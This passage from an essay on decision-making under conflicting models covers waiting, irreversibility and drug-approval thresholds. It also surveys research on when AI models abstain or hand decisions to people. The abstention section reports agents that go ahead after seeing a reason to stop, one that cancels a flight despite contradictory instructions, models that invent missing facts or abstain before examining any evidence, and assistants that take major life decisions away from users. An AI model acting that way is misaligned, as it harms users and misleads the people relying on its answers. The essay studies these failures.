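Many people also think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On this view, a planner who tears down drought defences shares the blame if the crops then fail, whereas one who leaves them alone and sees the valley flood has only failed to prevent harm. The distinction matters less for a public body whose job is to protect the region. A planner who accepts it can still quantify it. For example, counting the harm from a wrong change double would raise the likelihood ratio needed to replace drought defence with flood defence from 7/3 to 14/3.

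It seems better to add these reasons to the payoffs than to use them to label one option the default. Others can then question how much each reason counts, and strong enough evidence can outweigh it. After including them, the planner has no further reason to favour an option just because it came first.

### The value of waiting

Suppose the defences' benefits build up evenly over 16 years, and a one-year study will report whether the region faces floods or drought. The study is right 80% of the time, whichever is coming. If the region has no defences during that year, it loses a sixteenth of the benefit, or 5 points out of 80. Waiting and following the study is therefore worth 75 points under either model.

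This is 5 points more than the best immediate choice under the 0.3 model and 5 points less under the 0.8 model, as with the reviewer who charged a 5-point fee. The two models therefore lead to different choices about whether to wait, as well as about what to build.

The loss from waiting also depends on what defences the region has in the meantime. The table assumes the planner can replace an existing defence for free.

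| In place during the study | Gain from waiting at 0.3 | Gain from waiting at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +5 | −5 |
| Mixed scheme | +7.4 | −2.6 |
| Drought defence | +9.4 | −3.8 |
| Flood defence | +6.9 | 0 |

A region can wait without an expected loss under either model only if it already has flood defence, which is the best option under the 0.8 model.

A more accurate study can justify a longer wait. If the region has no defences and the study is right 90% of the time, a one-year wait is worthwhile under both models. A wait of two or three years is worthwhile only under the 0.3 model, and four years is too long under both.

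A weak study can be worse than none. If a study is right two-thirds of the time, no result would change which option is better under either model. The planner would therefore do better under both models to build at once, although the best thing to build differs between them. A planner who follows the worst-case rule would still wait, because following the study is worth 62.5 under both models and the mixed scheme is worth only 38.

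### When one choice cannot be undone

Waiting has an additional benefit when one of the options is permanent. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed this for the development of natural land, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. This benefit is now called *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, an irreversible act, and a chance to learn more.

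Suppose flood defence is permanent, but the planner can replace drought defence for free. Halfway through the project's life, everyone will learn for certain whether the region faces floods or drought. Half of each payoff comes before that point and half after.

| Plan | Expected value at 0.3 | Expected value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Build flood defence now | 30 | 80 |
| Build drought defence now, if nobody learns anything | 70 | 50 |
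| Build drought defence now, then use what everyone learns | 85 | 60 |

At 0.8, drought defence has an expected value of 10 in the first half. If the planner learns nothing, they then switch to flood defence and expect another 40. With the information, they are sure to have the right defence in the second half and get 50. The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two rows, which is 10 points at 0.8 and 15 at 0.3.

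Flood defence is the better first choice when the probability of floods is above 0.5, but the chance to learn raises that threshold to two-thirds. The models' probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, so they still lead to different first choices. If they had been 0.3 and 0.6, the higher threshold would have settled the conflict, because starting with drought defence would be better under both models.

Hanemann (1989) points out in *Information and the concept of option value* that this value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. At 0.8, the information makes starting with drought defence 10 points better, but building flood defence now is still the best plan, so the information adds nothing to the value of the best plan.

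The argument also depends on how people learn. As Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. If the planner could learn about the river only by building on it, keeping the drought defence would bring no new information, and the irreversible project might be the more informative choice.

Quasi-option value favours whichever option is easier to leave, which is not always the default. If drought defence were the permanent option and flood defence the replaceable one, the planner should start with flood defence whenever the probability of floods was above one-third.

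### The price of a strict approval threshold

The deliberate default in drug regulation is to keep a drug off the market until trials show that it works. If the drug does work, patients suffer while they wait. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how strict the approval threshold should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

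The usual threshold gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo instead looked for the threshold and trial size that would minimise the expected harm to patients, counting three kinds of harm:

- *Approving an ineffective drug* exposes patients to side effects. The harm is 0.07 per patient for every disease, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death.
- *Rejecting an effective drug* leaves patients with the disease. The harm per patient depends on how many people it kills and how badly it disables the rest.
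- *Running the trial* exposes some patients to a drug that may not work. If the drug does work, each additional patient in the trial also delays treatment for everyone else.

They gave each drug a 50% prior probability of working.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
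| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

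Their formula also gives the harm from using the stricter 2.5% threshold. With 1,027 patients in each group, a trial would reject an effective drug 19% of the time under that threshold, compared with 1.2% under the best threshold for pancreatic cancer. The stricter threshold would prevent some wrong approvals, but the additional wrong rejections would do about seven times as much harm as it prevented.

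This result depends on the prior, as the planner's choice does. If only one drug in ten worked and the trial stayed the same size, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would fall from 28% to about 9%. It would fall to the usual 2.5% if about 2% of drugs worked. For prostate cancer, 2.5% would be best if about 78% worked. People whose priors lie between 2% and 78% can therefore agree that the usual threshold is too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

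The figure for side effects is easier to question, because Montazerhodjat and Lo kept it the same for every drug to simplify the calculation, and some cancer drugs are very toxic. If the harm were ten times as great and only one drug in ten worked, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would be about 1.5%, stricter than the usual one. A more lenient threshold might also encourage companies to test less promising drugs, which would lower the share that work. So the exact percentages are uncertain, but the calculation is a good reason to let the threshold vary with the disease.

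In practice, the rules were once much stricter than a 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective drug. Regulators historically read the law as requiring two successful trials, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). If an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each of two independent trials, it has about a 0.06% chance of passing both. An effective drug with a 90% chance of passing each trial has an 81% chance of passing both.

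In 1997, Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to approve drugs based on one trial plus confirmatory evidence. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that approvals since 2017 have most often had one supporting study, and raises the concern that the evidence has become weaker. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, a draft the FDA issued in June 2026, explains how companies can rely on a single trial with confirmatory evidence. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the draft also allows some flexibility in the statistical criteria for a trial's success when a condition is serious or rare, or when patients lack good treatments. This flexibility is a step towards an approval threshold that depends on the harm from waiting.

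### Small steps

Building part of a project is a middle course between building all of it and doing nothing. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) list this among the strategies people use to avoid difficult decisions or make them easier, and they call the choice of such a strategy a *second-order decision*. Requiring strong evidence before a change is a *presumption*, like the presumption of innocence. Handing the choice to a reviewer is delegation, and taking any permitted option without a reason is picking. They suggest comparing these strategies by adding the burden of making the decision to the harm from mistakes.

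*Small steps* means making a limited decision now, preferably one that can be reversed, and leaving the larger question for later. For example, a couple might live together before deciding whether to marry, or a government might try out a few film subsidies before committing to a full programme. Small steps require little thought beforehand or at the time. Some psychologists associate them with steady success, but others associate them with repeated error.

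The planner could take a small step, such as building a trial flood barrier on one stretch of the river. This might reveal things that waiting would not, such as how the barrier affects the river downstream. Hanemann (1989) finds that some of the usual conclusions about option value need to change when land can be developed partially instead of all or nothing. But some projects are of little use in part. A barrier along a tenth of the river may just send the water around its end. And if each step makes the next one seem natural, the region can end up with a complete flood defence that nobody compared with drought defence.

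A planner can also overlook the choice between taking a small step and waiting. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI system correctly identifies the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is injured. Researchers who study such systems mostly ask whether people trust them to the right degree, but the hiker also had to decide whether to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. Waiting was also dangerous, because the storm was getting closer.

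### Acting on what the explanations share

A planner can sometimes find a step that makes sense whichever model is right. Pareschi (2026), in *Analytic Abduction*, develops this idea for situations with several competing explanations, using an invented outbreak of a respiratory illness. The illness has spread for eight weeks in two neighbouring cities, mostly among adults of working age. Three explanations survive, all of which involve transmission at work and at home:

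| Main reason for spread at work | Score | Evidence that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Some groups of workers take fewer precautions | 0.834 | Infection rates by occupation |
| Commuters carry the illness between workplaces | 0.783 | Commuter journeys compared with the dates when people fell ill |
| Workplaces have poor ventilation | 0.764 | Inspections of workplaces with many cases |

The scores measure how well each explanation fits the outbreak, based partly on how similar the written descriptions are and partly on expert judgement. They are not probabilities. To act on one explanation alone, the authorities would need it to score at least 0.70 and to beat the next-highest score by at least 0.093. All three score at least 0.70, but the leader is only 0.051 ahead.

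Pareschi proposes improving workplace ventilation and sick leave now, since both make sense under all three explanations. Campaigns aimed at particular groups of workers and changes to commuter transport would wait for the evidence in the last column. This seems better than acting on the top explanation alone or doing nothing, and the authorities know what to investigate next.

But a measure can fit every explanation and still not be worthwhile under all of them. Better ventilation might help a lot if poor air is the main problem, but very little if the main problem is that workers take few precautions. The authorities should therefore check that each measure is better than the default under every explanation, after counting its expense. They also need to limit how long they delay the other measures. Pareschi acknowledges that waiting does harm because the outbreak continues, yet the threshold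 and the required lead in the example stay the same however many people fall ill in the meantime.

The planner could take the same approach with a weather-warning system. If the system adds 6 points in either floods or drought and costs 4, it is worth having under both models. But its net gain is only 2 points, and the planner still has to choose between the two defences, a choice worth 40 points under one model and 60 under the other.

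Sometimes no useful measure makes sense under every explanation. This is more likely when more explanations survive. If the outbreak might also have been spreading mainly through schools, workplace measures could stop making sense under every explanation. Two explanations are enough to cause the problem if they call for opposite actions. A reservoir should be nearly empty before a flood, to hold the extra water, and nearly full before a drought. Raising or lowering the level therefore helps in one case and hurts in the other. Leaving it alone also favours one kind of weather over the other, so the planner has to compare the present level with the alternatives under some other rule.

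## Whether handovers to people work in practice

The planner could hand the choice between the two defences to a reviewer. The earlier calculations that made this look attractive assumed that the reviewer was right 80% or 90% of the time and that the planner knew which decision to send. When a machine handles many decisions, handing some to a person helps only if the machine recognises which ones to hand over and the person decides them better than the machine would have.

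Suppose a machine makes 100 decisions, and a person would do 30 points better on 20 of them and equally well on the other 80. If each handover subtracts 5 points, a machine that hands over exactly those 20 gains 500 points. A machine that hands over only 10 of those 20, along with 40 of the other 80, gains 250 points and loses 200, for a net gain of 50.

### AbstentionBench

Many tests of the first condition use questions that a language model should decline to answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions among ordinary ones. They give six reasons for abstaining:

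- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question has a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background information lacks a necessary fact.
- The user's intention is unclear.

Someone might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight, which makes the question unanswerable. For mathematics and science, the researchers made unanswerable copies of ordinary problems by deleting everything before the final question.

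A response counted as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. A second language model classified the responses, and its classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main score was *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

None of the models tested in 2025 did well on every set of questions. Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a medical set called MediQ. Larger versions of the same model were hardly any better than smaller ones. Most surprisingly, two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing facts, and sometimes expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer.

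Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the training is the cause, because it rewards correct answers to problems that always have one. Instructions on when to abstain improved the scores of both kinds of model, so part of the problem was easy to fix. These models are now old, and researchers have since tried to fix the training itself.

### Training models to stop

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared 83 people with several open models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The reasoning models were worse than people at recognising when to abstain. The models needed at most about a quarter of their written working to identify what was missing, but then carried on reasoning. A new reward that penalised this extra work improved abstention by 14.7% on average in four small models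 and shortened their working by 44%.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know". The reward c works much like a confidence target, since a model should attempt a problem only if its chance of success is above c.

Ordinary training with this reward often produced a model that always took the fallback. Once a model almost never attempts a problem, it almost never succeeds, and the training signal that could change its behaviour shrinks towards zero. Arora and colleagues therefore trained the model to maximise

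(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(probability of avoiding an error).

The logarithm of a probability falls very steeply as the probability approaches zero, so a model that has nearly stopped succeeding still has a strong incentive to try.

With c at 0.8, a small model's error rate on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. This is a large improvement, but the model had solved at most 21% of the problems before, so it now declined at least 73% of them. At most two-thirds of the answers it still gave were right, below the 80% required by the reward.

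The caution also carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of abstentions that were appropriate, rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. A standard model of the same size scored 0.590.

Arora and colleagues point out that AbstentionBench does not separate unanswerable questions from questions that are too hard for the model. The difference matters for handovers because a person may well be able to answer a question that is too hard for the model, but there is no benefit in handing over a question that nobody can answer.

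Another method needs no new training. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when a model answers but should have abstained, it has often answered a different question from the user's. For instance, a model that assumes the dog weighs 20 kg has answered a question about a 20 kg dog. The method reconstructs the question from the model's working alone and flags the answer if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. It did better than five existing methods in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset.

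### Paired tests of newer models

A model could get perfect recall by abstaining every time. Newer tests guard against this by pairing nearly identical tasks, one where the model should act and one where it should abstain.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions written from Arctic research. Each question had an option to abstain, and a second version replaced the right answer with a wrong one. With the right answer present, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63% across the models. Removing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points).

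Astra therefore abstained about 63% of the time when the right answer was listed and 74% when it was not. The benchmark counts the 63% as mistakes, which seems harsh because the questions concern obscure findings, and without knowledge of a finding, a model can't determine whether the right answer is listed. Abstaining may then be sensible, and if so, a specialist might be able to help.

A model that gives up before looking at the evidence is harder to excuse. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents (models that can take actions such as opening a file) used tools to examine four decades of satellite images and answer questions about changes to the land. The table covers questions that asked the agent to recognise something, all of which had an answer, and 12 questions with too little evidence, which each agent attempted three times.

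| Model | Abstained on recognition questions | Abstained when evidence was insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2% | 35 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4.6% | 35 of 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.7% | 36 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.8% | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 5 of 36 |

Current models can do well on both sides, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did, though 12 questions is a small sample. When GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra abstained on recognition questions, they had made a median of two or three tool calls and mostly hadn't viewed an image. If they handed over those cases, people would have to do work the agents had barely started.

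Agents that act on the world do worse. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, a single change to the second task gave the agent a reason to stop or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, while acting at random would succeed in at most 25%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped.

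Conflicting evidence, the category closest to the planner's problem, was the hardest. In one task, a file's own record gave 2024 as the approved version of a document, while an official registry gave 2025. The models handled an average of 28% of such pairs correctly, and none exceeded 40%. These results are a poor basis for relying on an agent to notice that two climate reports disagree and pass the decision to the planner.

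The agents didn't always stop when they noticed a problem. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's output and went ahead. In another task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. The agents were no better at stopping when a task would change something, such as sending money, than when it only required a report.

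*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found similar behaviour in models that plan actions for robots. The models abstained on between 9.2% and 39.0% of 6,069 instructions, mostly when an object was missing and less often when the instruction could refer to several objects, as with the two bowls that made KnowNo ask for help. Models in the GPT 5.4 family abstained less when they used more reasoning effort.

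### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the question

A machine can decide which questions to hand over to a person based on its confidence in its answers, as under Chow's rule. This works badly if the machine is confident about questions it should not answer.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) separated these two kinds of doubt in five small models. It sorted questions into those a model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those that had no answer. A model gave higher probabilities to the words of its answer when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. But the probabilities were about the same for wrong answers and for answers to unanswerable questions.

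Wagner measured how well different signals distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. His measure is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen question of one kind above a randomly chosen question of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. He used two sets of questions, one from a benchmark and one from Reddit users. About a quarter of the Reddit questions had a false premise.

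| Signal | Benchmark questions | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| The model's internal activity | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| The words of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |

The near-perfect benchmark scores are misleading, because a simple program could reach 0.87 using only the words in each question. On the Reddit questions, whose wording gave few clues, the internal signal was only moderately good, but confidence in the answer was almost useless. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have some internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it by abstaining.

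Models asked to check the premises of a question objected to sound questions about as readily as to flawed ones. When Wagner gave that instruction only for questions that the internal signal had flagged, the share of objections that were justified tripled. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of doubt also helped. In an 8-billion-parameter model, two thresholds kept 75% of the correct answers while limiting both kinds of error, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold.

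An adviser who relies on a language model could run into the same difficulty. If the adviser asks for the probability of floods, the model might read both climate reports correctly and confidently answer 0.55. Each step looks sound, but the adviser has assumed that the evidence supports a single figure. Checking confidence in the answer might not reveal that assumption.

Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence on long tasks did not consistently beat a simple baseline, and that averaging over all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. An agent that passes an overall test of its confidence may therefore still be overconfident just before an important final step.

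### Kidneys and life decisions

Some decisions are hard because people's values conflict. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked language models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and compared their choices with those of people in earlier studies. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents.

When a coin flip was available, people chose it fairly regularly across the pairs of patients, but the models almost never did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still far less often than people. Most models were just as decisive when the third option was "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

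Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on the choices of 132 people. This improved the models' predictions of the same people's later choices by up to about 20 percentage points, and the models began to flip coins. But they mostly flipped coins in different cases from the people. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

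The study tested models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Human hesitation may also be the wrong standard, since some people may flip a coin only to avoid feeling responsible. But a hospital that relied on one of these models to flag difficult cases would have received almost none.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants leave important decisions to their users. In 500 simulated requests, a user asked the assistant to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promised to act on the answer. The user also gave reasons for not deciding alone, such as stress. Another language model scored each reply, deducting points for behaviour that took the decision away from the user.

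| Developer | Average score for leaving the decision to the user |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% |
| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| OpenAI | 26.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% |

The average for the 25 models was 39.2%. Models from the same developer could differ widely, with OpenAI's o3 at 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 at 3.5%. A typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

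The case for the assistant holding back is less clear here. A user who is too stressed to think clearly may benefit from a recommendation, and these users had explicitly asked for one. The human raters in the study also often disagreed with each other, and Sturgeon and colleagues do not treat the ratings as the truth. They also warn against using the benchmark as a ranking.

The low scores may reflect the models' habits more than their abilities. In Du's experiment, models almost always left the decision to the users when told to, but rarely did so otherwise. A planner who wants to make the decision personally should therefore tell the model at the start.

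### Whether people then do better

Even if a machine hands over the right cases, the person may not improve on its answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

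On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people without AI (0.53 to 0.74). The loss came mainly from tasks where people chose among fixed options, as the planner does. In tasks such as writing, people working with AI did slightly better than either alone, but this could have been chance.

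The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better to begin with. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel task, people seem to have overruled good advice from the AI. Across all the experiments, combining people with AI gained 0.46 when people were better alone and lost 0.54 when the AI was better alone. AI has improved a great deal since June 2023, so it is probably the better of the two more often now, and an average from that period is mainly of historical interest.

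The people in those experiments also had little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. A typical study had a single session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave feedback in any condition. The table compares people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, with 95% intervals.

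| | Without feedback | With feedback | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Studies where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

(The last column isn't exactly the gap between the other two, because the analysis averages over many statistical models.)

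Explanations without feedback were clearly associated with worse results. This makes sense, since an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people who never learn the right answer can't find out which explanations to trust. The evidence that feedback helps is weaker. Both intervals for studies with feedback include zero, and the estimate for feedback with explanations is based on only 24 of the 370 results. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues describe the evidence as tentative.

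The planner's reviewer would have trouble getting useful feedback, because it takes years to learn whether a flood scheme works, and the reviewer may have retired by then. The reviewer could practise on old projects whose results are known, provided the files don't reveal those results.

### Advice and handover

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. In a handover, by contrast, the machine passes on the whole case and may not suggest an answer. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. The average gain from combining them in these three was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain.

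Handover avoids one problem with advice, because a person who never sees the machine's answer can't rely on it too much or wrongly reject it. In the hotel task, the machine could have kept the reviews it judged accurately, and people could not have overruled it on those.

But handover also gives people the hardest cases. Suppose a machine that reads medical scans hands over the quarter it is most likely to get wrong. A doctor who reads 85% of all scans correctly might be right about 95% of the easier ones and only 55% of those handed over. If the machine would have read 60% of those correctly, handing them over makes the results worse, despite the doctor's good overall record.

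Researchers who study deferral often use simulated experts or answers people gave earlier, as Mou and colleagues did when they studied tired experts. Such data can show how well a rule would have divided the cases, but not what people do when they know a case was passed to them because the machine could not decide it. They might take more care, or assume the case is hopeless.

A more direct test would take the cases a machine selects for handover and randomly leave some of them with the machine. In medicine, the test would also have to run under normal working conditions. A drop in accuracy like the one Mou and colleagues cite for radiologists over a morning could easily cancel the benefit of a handover, and a test with rested doctors would miss it.

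### Judging a handover without a right answer

Most of these experiments score people and machines against known right answers. The planner will eventually learn whether floods or drought came, but can infer little from that one outcome about whether the decision was good. If the probability of floods is 0.8, building flood defences is the right choice, even though drought will come one time in five.

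A long record would be more informative, but by the usual statistical standards it takes about 120 decisions to distinguish a reviewer who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time. Assessing reviewers separately on floods and droughts would take about 240. One region will never produce that many, so the record would have to include decisions about other regions, and someone would have to judge whether those regions were similar enough.

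An easier check is to give the reviewer the same file twice, some months apart. A reviewer who in effect chooses at random will often give different answers, and is worth only 45 points under either climate model after the 5-point fee. The check can expose a bad reviewer, but passing it doesn't show that a reviewer is good, because someone who always recommends flood defence would also pass.

When values conflict, even a long record doesn't help. Researchers sometimes treat the majority's choice as the right answer, but this gives a higher score to a machine that hides disagreement. Suppose 60% of people would give a kidney to one patient and 40% to another. A machine that always picks the first patient agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while one that picks each patient as often as people do agrees only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), although it reflects their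 views better. Dickerson and colleagues therefore argue that a system should also represent the range of reasonable judgements and show uncertainty where people have it.

Researchers can still test whether a machine detects a conflict between priors. They could give it two versions of the planner's file, one with flood probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 and the other with 0.3 and 0.8. The machine should recommend flood defence in the first version, and report the conflict or hand over the decision in the second. The second answer is right only if the planner wants to hear about conflicts, since a planner who averages the models would expect a recommendation in both versions. So the instructions must state the planner's rule before anyone can score the machine.

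Sometimes the planner hands over a decision because other people have a right to make it. If the valley's residents and the farmers will bear the risk, it makes more sense to check whether they understand the choice than to score their vote for accuracy, because the vote isn't a forecast. The planner could ask a sample of them which defence is best under each model. If many get this wrong, the report needs rewriting before they vote.
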